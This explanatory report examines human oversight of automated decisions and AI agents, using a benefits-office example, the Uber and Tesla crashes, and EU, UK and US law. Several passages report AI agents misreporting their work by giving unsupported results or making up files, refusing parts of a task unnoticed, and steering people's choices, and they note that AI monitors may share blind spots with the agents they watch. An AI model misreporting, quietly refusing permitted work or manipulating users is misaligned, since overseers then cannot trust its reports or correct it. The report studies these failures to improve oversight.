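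The Anthropic estimate covers dedicated safety review on one platform. Engineers also see agents' work when they supervise a task or merge code, so people may still look at some of the rest. Fifty transcripts a week might be enough if the automated stages reliably picked out the worst ones, but Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". They also warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch, but give no measurement of how often this happens.

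Even when a person reviews a flag promptly, stopping the agent can take hours. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A surge of flags could cause much longer delays. Reviewing 5,000 flags at 50 a week would take almost two years, although a company would presumably assign more reviewers in an emergency.

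People have kept most of the decision-making. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that people still set the overall direction of research and that senior staff and safety committees approve major steps such as releases. They cite a project from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* in which agents designed every experiment and a person's only meaningful role was to set the direction. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that, according to Anthropic, Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work the company measured.

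Pistillo and colleagues also say that companies expect the whole transfer to be complete between 2027 and 2028. They cite a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and a post by OpenAI. Even if agents can build their own successors by then, a company could still require a person to approve each release.

The report expects competition to erode such requirements. The faster agents work, the more time skipping human review saves relative to the total. Suppose a software change takes nine hours to write and one hour to review. If an agent writes it in six minutes, the review goes from a tenth of the total time to more than nine tenths, and dropping the review would make the process 11 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the constraint at Anthropic.

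### Repeated requests for approval

Many agent tools ask the user's permission before they run a command or change a file. Going by Anthropic's monitoring figures, a person who approved actions in the monitor's place, at two seconds each, would spend about 26 hours clicking for every action the monitor blocked. Someone who approved everything without looking would agree with the monitor more than 99.99% of the time. A very high approval rate therefore can't show whether users are paying attention, and neither can a low override rate.

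*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agent design weakens the abilities people need to oversee agents. Users have to pursue their own goals and supervise the agent at the same time. Repeated approval requests cause "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Plans, commands and results also arrive faster than people can read them, so people take shortcuts. In one study the paper cites, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. Users also do less of the work themselves, so they lose track of the details and, over time, may lose some of their skill.

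The paper adds that careless approval could also affect the agents, because developers may treat approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate an agent. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would make careless approval even easier.

This is a position paper with no new data, and the effect on training is a hypothesis. Much of its evidence concerns people who use AI to do their work, and supervising an agent may not have the same effect. A programmer who wrote code every morning and supervised agents every afternoon might stay skilled and still be too tired to read the fortieth request. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user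 has to authorise. That difference makes adapting harder, but not impossible.

### A company that doubled its output

Some evidence suggests that a company can reduce human checking without an obvious drop in quality. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) that each engineer merged into the shared code per month.

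The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. After adjusting for company-wide changes, He and colleagues attribute a smaller, 1.46-fold increase to the developers' own use of AI. Developers chose when to start using AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

Over the same period, human review became thinner:

| Share of pull requests | At first | By the end |
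|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Yet the share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change stayed roughly flat. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than to open a new feature. If the lost human reviews had been catching many serious errors that AI review missed, reversals would probably have become more common.

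These measures can still miss a lot. The merge rate depends partly on how strict the reviewers are, so it is of little use once the reviewing has changed. Developers reverse a change only if somebody notices a problem and reversing it is the easiest remedy. The figures don't capture undiscovered security holes or code that works today but that nobody will understand next year. He and colleagues say their data do not cover defects, incidents or maintainability, and claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality.

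Evidence is mixed on whether reviewers accept AI-written code without checking it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI help were closed without an explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied received more comments, on average, than those written by people. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in public code from 224 organisations, AI-assisted pull requests typically had a review rate about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap.

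At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, and they received slightly more comments. The larger problem was volume, since the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

### Approving every action or only the irreversible ones

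If the benefits office's reviewers had to approve all 50 of the agent's steps on each flagged claim, they would face 67,500 requests and have 3.2 seconds for each in their 60 hours. Approving only the deduction would leave them the 2 minutes and 40 seconds per claim they have now. Nobody can usefully review a step in three seconds, so the office would do better to have its reviewers check only the actions it can't undo.

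The agent has to ask before it takes such an action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who is asked afterwards is only being notified and has no control. Rolling back an agent's actions may not work either, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns. The benefits office can refund the cleaner's money, but that can't undo an eviction.

Somebody also has to decide in advance which actions are irreversible, which isn't always obvious. An email asking the cleaner's employer for a payslip tells the employer that the office is investigating the cleaner, and the office can't take that back, even though the request looks like harmless information-gathering. Automated monitors don't remove the need for this judgement because, as Pistillo and colleagues note, the classifiers companies use to block risky actions stop only what somebody has defined as risky.

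Requiring approval only for irreversible actions can also delay the discovery of errors. When the agent records the cleaner's February wages under March, the entry is easy to reverse, so the agent doesn't ask for approval. The reviewer first sees the case at the deduction, many steps later. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the person all the related changes together. In the benefits office, the agent could stop after assigning all the wages to months and show the reviewer the list beside the payslips. This would add a second request per claim, leaving the reviewer half as much time for each, but the reviewer would see the error before the agent used it in later steps.

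Approving every action still makes sense for a short task, or for a new agent's first few claims, when the office doesn't yet know what kinds of mistakes the agent makes.

### The agent's own account and independent evidence

A reviewer also needs something to check the agent's work against. The agent's own summary is the easiest thing to read, but it won't include errors the agent missed. Agents can also misreport what they did. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by giving unsupported results or making up files.

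According to Webull, Anthropic disclosed that Claude agents had once refused parts of a task, and that the people running them did not notice until a manual review three days later. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post apparently about the same case, describes a dashboard that looked fine while nobody opened the underlying notebook. It adds that people now often check progress scores, test results and model-written summaries instead of the work itself.

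An agent's account can also steer a decision. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which researchers secretly assigned AI agents an option to favour, and the people working with the agents chose that option 86% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues don't give the rate at which people would have chosen it anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how much the agents influenced them.

Reading the raw log of everything the agent did would avoid the summary's omissions, but this is often impossible. To produce its proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in mathematics, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person reading full-time would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read the text those agents generated. Software can check the proof without anyone reading that text, because it can verify each logical step by fixed rules, but people still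 have to confirm that the proven statement is the one they care about.

Most decisions have no equivalent of a proof checker, but some steps within them do. The cleaner's debt will look well founded if the benefits office's reviewer reads "March income confirmed from payroll data" in the agent's summary, but if the office gets the payslip directly from her employer, the reviewer can see that the pay period is February. A simple program could make this check for every claim, and it would not repeat the agent's mistake unless its programmer had also confused the date of payment with the month of work.

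## Who answers for the outcome

Suppose none of these checks catches the mistake, and the benefits office takes money out of the cleaner's next payment. If she asks who is responsible, she could mean who caused the deduction, who had control over it, who is to blame, who is legally liable, or who owes her an explanation. These questions can have different answers.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated such distinctions with a story about a ship's captain who gets drunk and wrecks the ship. A court convicts the captain of negligence, but the captain's employer must pay for the losses. *The Responsibilities of Agents* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) uses the story to explain when somebody is morally responsible for a bad result. The person must have had a duty to prevent it, their conduct must be a key part of the explanation, and they must have been capable of acting responsibly,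 which includes having access to the relevant facts. A captain who drank because of severe clinical anxiety might have caused the wreck without being to blame for it.

Rubel and colleagues add that when someone is responsible, other people can fairly ask them to explain what they intended and why they acted as they did.

### One wrong deduction, four parties

Suppose the supplier's engineers tested the model before the launch and found that late wages often led to wrong flags. They told the manager who was buying it and offered to add a field for comments, which would have taken three months. She decided not to wait and set the threshold at 0.6.

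| Meaning of "responsible" | Who it falls on | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the deduction | The reviewer, among others | Without the click there would have been no deduction, though the threshold and the record were causes too |
| Having had control over the missing comment | The supplier | Only its engineers could add a field to the record |
| Being to blame | The manager | She knew about the fault and could have waited |
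| Being legally liable | The office | The decision is legally the office's, so it has to repay the cleaner |
| Owing an explanation | All of them, each for their own part | Only the manager can explain the launch, and only the reviewer can explain the click |

If the engineers had kept their finding to themselves, they would be to blame instead of the manager. If the reviewer had read the cleaner's comment and confirmed the debt anyway, the reviewer would also be to blame, and the manager would be no less responsible. The office would have to repay the cleaner in every case.

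### Whether machines that learn leave a gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a machine does, because people can be responsible only for what they can foresee and control. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer decides how it behaves and the operator follows the manual, so one or the other can answer for an accident. A machine that learns from data changes its behaviour in ways that neither of them can predict. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

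Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), argued that a responsibility gap would come from people's choices, not from the technology's complexity. People decide whether to release a system they can't fully predict, and they can set rules for who answers for it. On this view, designers and the organisations that use their systems remain answerable. If they say they couldn't have known what a system would do, that is a reason to ask why they used it.

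The benefits office example supports Johnson's side. Nobody could have predicted that this cleaner's claim would score 0.74, but the manager knew, or could have found out, that the model would wrongly flag about 950 of the 10,000 claims. Someone who chooses to run a system with a known error rate can answer for its errors without having foreseen any particular one.

Matthias's argument is stronger when a system fails in a way that reasonable testing would not have revealed, as a long chain of AI agents might. Perhaps nobody is to blame in such a case. But the same is true of some accidents caused by people, and a court or a statute can still make someone pay for the damage. So any gap is mainly in blame. An organisation can close the other gaps by deciding in advance who will explain the system's errors and who will pay for them.

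### Blaming the nearest person, and blaming the system

A more common problem may be that the wrong person gets the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame a human operator who had little control over an automated system. Elish calls this operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology. Elish says this can happen by accident or on purpose.

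The office's reviewers could easily become scapegoats. They have 2 minutes and 40 seconds per claim, and when a newspaper hears about the cleaner, the manager can truthfully say that a member of staff confirmed the debt. Other people involved in a decision can also be blamed. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) cites a warning that both doctors and patients could become scapegoats for an opaque medical system if hospitals involve them in its decisions.

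People in charge can also use the system to avoid responsibility for their decisions. Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering, comparing it to mixing illegal cash into the takings of an honest business. In their example, a university department chair wants to abolish a subject without having to face its supporters. The chair appoints a committee whose members all want to abolish it, then tells anyone who complains that the committee decided.

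In their definition, somebody launders their agency if they:

1. are morally responsible for some area,
2. give another person, process or body a part in causing what happens there,
3. present that person or process as neutral, reliable or otherwise fit for the job,
4. thereby obscure how much they themselves caused, and
5. as a result, fail to account properly for what they are responsible for.

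The last condition separates laundering from honest delegation. If the chair had set up the committee because they believed the department should be run democratically, they would owe the department an explanation of that choice and could give one, even if the result was just as predictable.

In 2017, journalists at ProPublica found that they could use Facebook's automated system to aim advertisements at people in a category called "Jew hater". Facebook explained that algorithms had generated such categories from what users entered in their profiles, and a senior executive said the company had never intended or anticipated this use. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why Facebook had so few people checking what the system offered to advertisers.

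The manager at the benefits office would be laundering her agency if she told the cleaner that "an objective system identified the overpayment" and left out that she had set the threshold and knew about the late wages. She would not be laundering it if she published the threshold, the share of flags that are wrong and her reasons for accepting that share. Her decision might still be bad, but the cleaner could argue with it.

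### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions that an organisation needs to meet before anything goes wrong. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The tracing condition requires that the result can be traced to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

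Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision, and having someone do so doesn't guarantee that the system meets them. The office's system fails the tracking condition because its output depends on how much the cleaner received in March, while the office's rules depend on when she earned the money. It might also fail the tracing condition. The engineers understand the model but think the office is responsible for how staff use it. If the manager had accepted that responsibility without understanding the model, nobody involved would meet both parts of the tracing condition.

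### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car that was driving itself for Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives the sequence:

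| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Vasquez looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected Herzberg, whom it classified at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determined that a collision was imminent, too late to avoid it within its braking limits |
| About 1 second | Vasquez looked up |
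| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez began to steer |

Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could only soften an impact, and relied on the operator to brake hard instead. It had also turned off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking during tests, and reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Uber could review operators' behaviour on past trips but rarely did.

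The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. The board does not assign blame, by regulation, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits over damages. The board's chairman at the time called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber (Insurance Journal, 2019).

Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide but declined to charge Uber, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer said that with only one employee in the car, a crash had been bound to happen eventually. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* reports that Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, and questions whether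 anyone in Vasquez's position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly.

Vasquez had more control than the people Elish has in mind, though, and she deserved some of the blame. Her job was to watch the road throughout, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Her lawyers said that she was reading work messages, but her phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme. Elish's idea better describes how the blame was shared out. The NTSB called long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", so Uber had given her alone a task that people predictably do badly. Only she got a criminal record.

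There was hardly a responsibility gap here. Uber expected its unfinished system to fail sometimes, which is why it paid someone to sit in the car, even though nobody could have predicted how the system would classify Herzberg from one moment to the next. Its engineers could also fix the fault. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from six months later recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

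The failure is clearer under the tracking condition than under the tracing condition. The system detected a woman crossing in front of the car, a highly relevant fact, but did not slow down for her. Vasquez had received training and understood how the system worked, so the outcome does trace back to somebody. But according to the NTSB, the people who chose to leave her alone in the car had not adequately recognised how likely she was to stop paying attention. They are still answerable for that failure, because the risk was well known.

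### The verdict against Tesla

A Florida jury divided responsibility more evenly. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near Key Largo using Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed but requires the driver to pay attention. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was badly injured.

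Much of the evidence was against McGee. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that he had pressed the accelerator to exceed Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that road, and that a message had warned him that the cruise control would not brake while he did so. He admitted that it was his job to notice stop signs. Both sides also accepted that he was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash in the final five seconds.

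Tesla controlled other things, at other times. It stated in the owner's manual that Autosteer, the steering feature, was for highways and limited-access roads, but it let drivers use Autopilot on roads like this one. The car detected the parked Chevrolet and a pedestrian but did not sound an alarm. McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in the three months he had owned the car. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, put the car into Park and back into Drive, and continued with Autopilot on. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. The US road safety regulator later found that Autopilot's controls did too little to keep drivers attentive, and that its name could lead them to trust it too much.

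Tesla asked the judge to end the case before trial, arguing that the driver was at fault, but she refused. According to *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025), she wrote that McGee's admission did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the victims in this case were bystanders. In an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla.

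In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, it valued the harm at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share of the total is:

0.33 × ($59 million + $70 million) ≈ $42.6 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, bringing the total to about $243 million. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and in November 2026 it was still urging the appeals court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims' side says the jury heard enough evidence that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

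The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the award has no legal basis, partly because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But punitive damages depend on how bad the defendant's own conduct was, not on its share of responsibility for the crash, and a company with a third of the responsibility could have behaved very badly. Tesla's other argument, that it did not show the "reckless disregard for human life" that Florida law requires, is better. The appeals court could accept it without changing the jury's finding that Tesla was 33% responsible.

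The case also shows how an organisation can have a person in the loop and still fail the tracing condition. McGee accepted that he was responsible for the car, but he believed it would stop for a parked vehicle. Tesla knew far more about what the car could do and how he was using it, but maintained that the driver was responsible. If the verdict stands, companies will find it harder to rely on a warning when their own records show that a user ignores it. The benefits office has the same kind of records in its logs of how reviewers handle claims.

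### European law on automated decisions

The two crashes came to court after the harm had happened, but other laws specify in advance what part a person must play. The best known is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

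Under guidance from European data protection authorities, an organisation can't avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions just by having someone click "confirm" at the end. A person's involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The reviewer who confirmed the cleaner's debt from a label on a screen would probably not meet this standard.

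In December 2023, the EU's highest court rejected another way of avoiding responsibility. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a poor score for a loan applicant known in the case as OQ, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, and the German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all such cases. Otherwise, nobody could have given OQ a proper explanation, because the bank did not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA, which did, would not officially have made a decision.

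Under this judgment, a score's legal status depends partly on what other people do with it. Suppose a separate company scored the benefits office's claims. If the office's reviewers dismissed 80% of the wrong flags, as the independent team does, the company could argue that the reviewers made the decisions. If they confirmed nearly every flag, the company itself could be making automated decisions under Article 22, even though its software hadn't changed.

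The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. Human oversight under Article 14 is meant to "prevent or minimize the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights" (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić). The article requires suppliers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

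The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for high-risk uses such as benefits, hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until December 2027, a benefits office in the EU must comply mainly with the GDPR and national law.

Articles 14 and 26 cover information, authority and skill, three of the four things a useful override requires. Neither mentions the fourth, time, although "support" could include it. The duty on automation bias also looks weak, since the radiologists in the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues were wary of AI advice but still followed it.

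### The UK and American states

The UK inherited Article 22 and then loosened it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can now make most significant decisions without a person, as long as they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, which many benefit claims contain. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying this test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling.

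This moves the person from before the decision to after it. The cleaner could ask for a human review once she had the letter, but a claimant who was too frightened or too busy to object would never get one. The Robodebt scheme also relied on claimants to come forward and correct its mistakes. But a person who hears from the claimant knows things that a reviewer with a label does not, so one real review on request may be worth more than 1,350 quick clicks.

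Some US states reserve particular steps for people. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on the grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, can make that decision. The law sets no minimum time for the decision. A law Arizona passed in 2025 comes closer to defining the reviewer's role by requiring an insurer's medical director to review such a denial personally and use independent medical judgement.

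California's privacy regulations take a different approach to firing. From January 2027, businesses that use software to make significant decisions about people, including whether to dismiss them, must tell workers beforehand and generally offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person. The software counts as having made the decision unless someone knows how to interpret its output, reviews that output along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. An employer can check its procedure against these three requirements more easily than against the word "meaningful".

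### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

The legal and technology scholar Ben Green thinks that rules like these do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found, as quoted by Kandikatla and Radeljić, that "people are unable to perform the desired oversight functions". He also objected that the policies "legitimize government uses of faulty and controversial algorithms" without fixing the underlying faults. An agency that could not otherwise defend a model can get it approved by promising that a person will check the results. When the model fails, the agency and its supplier can blame that person, so the law would be creating what Elish calls crumple zones.

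Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject it.

His first objection generalizes too broadly about people. The call workers in Allegheny County caught many wrong scores, and a few of the bail judges beat their algorithm. But most of the judges did not, which is enough to support the second objection. When legislators vote for a system because a person will check it, usually nobody has measured how well that person's checking works.

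Institutional review can fail too. Amsterdam followed much of Green's advice on its welfare model, and most of the bodies it consulted approved, but the model still failed its pilot. The Participation Council had objected, so a review that gave it a veto would have stopped the project earlier. But no committee that approves a model in advance can foresee the details of each case, such as one cleaner's wages arriving late.

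There is also a practical reason to keep the existing rules, whatever one thinks of a general right to a human decision: they give the person affected a legal basis for going to court. OQ could challenge SCHUFA because of Article 22. If a government repealed such rules before setting up the institutions Green wants, claimants would have neither to rely on.

The two kinds of oversight are compatible, provided that an agency can't use an untested reviewer to justify approving a model. The benefits office makes 330 errors with independent reviewers, 777 with deferential ones and 500 if it flags nothing. Under Green's proposal, the office would have to find out which kind of reviewers it has before it sends the first letter. Either team could satisfy an oversight rule that required only a person with the right training and authority.

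## Designing a handoff and testing whether it works

Green wants agencies to prove that human oversight works before they rely on it. For the benefits office, that means designing a handoff that gives reviewers what they need, then measuring whether it improves their decisions. Pilots and hospital doctors have spent decades improving handoffs, though theirs are between people.

### How pilots and doctors hand over

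When two pilots can both reach the controls, each may think the other is flying. According to the FAA's *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995), guidance from the US aviation regulator, such misunderstandings have led to many accidents, particularly between instructors and students. To prevent this, the instructor says, "You have the flight controls," the student answers, "I have the flight controls," and the instructor repeats the first sentence. The instructor should also look to confirm that the student has them. When handing back, the student keeps flying until the instructor has taken over, so that someone is always flying.

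The FAA calls this procedure proven but gives no accident figures. Still, it takes only seconds, and it includes a reply, which many software handoffs lack. When the benefits office's software puts the cleaner's claim in a queue, nothing confirms that anyone has taken it on.

*Change of Controls*, from SPHAIR, a Swiss programme for aspiring pilots, warns against confusing a transfer of the controls with a transfer of command. The pilot in command can take the controls back at any time. Similarly, when a reviewer takes over a claim, the manager still decides the threshold and the design of the record.

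Doctors have more to pass on at the end of a shift. *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents* describes I-PASS, a five-part protocol that many American hospitals use. The departing doctor says how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what still needs doing, and explains what might go wrong and how to respond. The doctor taking over then restates the main points, which shows whether they understood.

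*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) tested the I-PASS handoff protocol with trainee doctors in nine hospitals. The hospitals also trained the doctors in communication, had senior staff observe handoffs and ran a campaign to keep the protocol in use. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Preventable injuries fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100, and handoffs took no longer than before, according to Medical Xpress (2014).

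The study compared each hospital with itself at an earlier date. Soon's *Does a Structured Handover Actually Reduce Errors?* points out that the study had no randomisation and no concurrent control group, so other changes may have contributed. The study also can't separate the effect of the five-part format from that of the training.

A later study in 32 hospitals, *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and O'Toole, 2022), found a similar pattern. Receivers restated the main points in 83% of spoken handoffs, up from 31%. Major harmful events linked to handoffs fell from 1.7 to 0.9 per doctor per year, according to ACP Hospitalist (2022). But the trainees, who knew about the programme, reported these events themselves in a survey that 58.6% of them answered.

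Better handoffs don't always lead to measurably better results. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, found that surgical teams improved on eight of nine measures of handoff quality, but readmissions and several complications did not change significantly. These outcomes have many causes besides handoffs, so the study may have missed a small benefit. Still, an office shouldn't assume that a more complete form means fewer errors.

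### What the reviewer should receive

A useful handoff record for a flagged claim needs at least six entries. Like a patient summary, it should include the evidence, in the claimant's own words where possible. It should also state the action the software proposes, how much doubt remains, who now decides, and the deadline. Finally, it should list what nobody has checked, because people tend to assume a blank means there is no problem, as the clinicians may have done when the AI system abstained.

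For the cleaner's claim, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Form: total received in March, with the comment "February wages paid late, in March". Payroll data: two payments in March |
| Proposed action | Recover the March overpayment from her next benefit payment |
| Remaining doubt | About 30% of flags are right. This one is wrong if one of the two payments was for work in February |
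| Not checked | The pay periods on her payslips; her housing costs. Nobody has contacted her employer |
| Who decides | The reviewer named here, who can confirm the flag, dismiss it, or pause the deduction and ask the employer |
| Deadline | 14 May. If nobody has decided by then, her benefit continues and the claim goes to the team leader |

The deadline needs a default outcome for cases that nobody reviews in time, because otherwise the outcome depends on the backlog. Here the default protects the cleaner, much as the student pilot keeps flying until the instructor takes over. An office more worried about missing overpayments than about making wrongful demands might choose a different default.

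The software should fill in the "not checked" entry by starting with a fixed list of checks and removing those it has completed. If a language model wrote the entry without that list, it could leave out a check it had missed.

The reviewer can complete the exchange by entering the month the cleaner earned each payment, instead of clicking "confirm". The software then shows what it will do next, such as cancelling the deduction. If the cleaner still has to appeal, the appeals officer receives the whole record, not just a label that a colleague has confirmed.

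The record should also tell reviewers what their job is. In Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, four groups of three people with relevant expertise had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. One of their main requests was to understand their role and tasks clearly. The workshops collected opinions and did not measure whether a clearer role would help reviewers catch more errors.

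### Two guides to human oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) sets out four conditions for effective oversight, taken from earlier research. Reviewers need a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the decision, real freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the job.

Reviewers can have the formal power to override an algorithm but be unable to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this. Reviewers' intentions matter too. The EDPS describes experiments in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more inclined to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put their company's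 interests ahead of fairness. An office that rewards reviewers for the money they recover should expect them to put recovering money ahead of fairness.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely and less severe. It can do this in three ways, in order of increasing difficulty: people take over when the system fails, they catch its errors, or they and the system together do better than either alone.

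The framework also divides oversight into three layers. In the benefits office, a reviewer corrects one claim at a time, an analyst looks for patterns across thousands of claims and can have the model or the record changed, and a compliance officer enforces the law. The EDPS concentrates on people who can intervene before a decision takes effect, and considers that stage the most consequential. But dismissing the cleaner's flag doesn't add the missing comment field to the record, so the layered approach is more useful for faults like this.

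The two guides seem to disagree about adding a second reviewer. The EDPS recommends it for critical decisions, with either one person checking the other's decision or both deciding separately. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hypothetical hiring system, they found a risk that each of two overseers would leave the responsibility to the other. An office can get the benefit and reduce the risk by having both reviewers decide without seeing each other's answer and naming one person to settle disagreements.

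Neither guide sets a minimum standard for oversight. The EDPS calls for standard measures, and Gaube and colleagues describe testing as an open problem. They tried their framework on four example systems and showed that people could fill in the template, but they did not show that it prevented any harm. An office that uses either guide still has to run its own tests.

### Comparing the person, the system and both together

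The FAA's 2003 design standard for automation requires the complete system to be tested with representative users before anyone relies on it, both in normal operation and when the automation fails. The basic test for a decision pipeline uses the same cases to compare the person alone, the system alone, and the person with the system's help.

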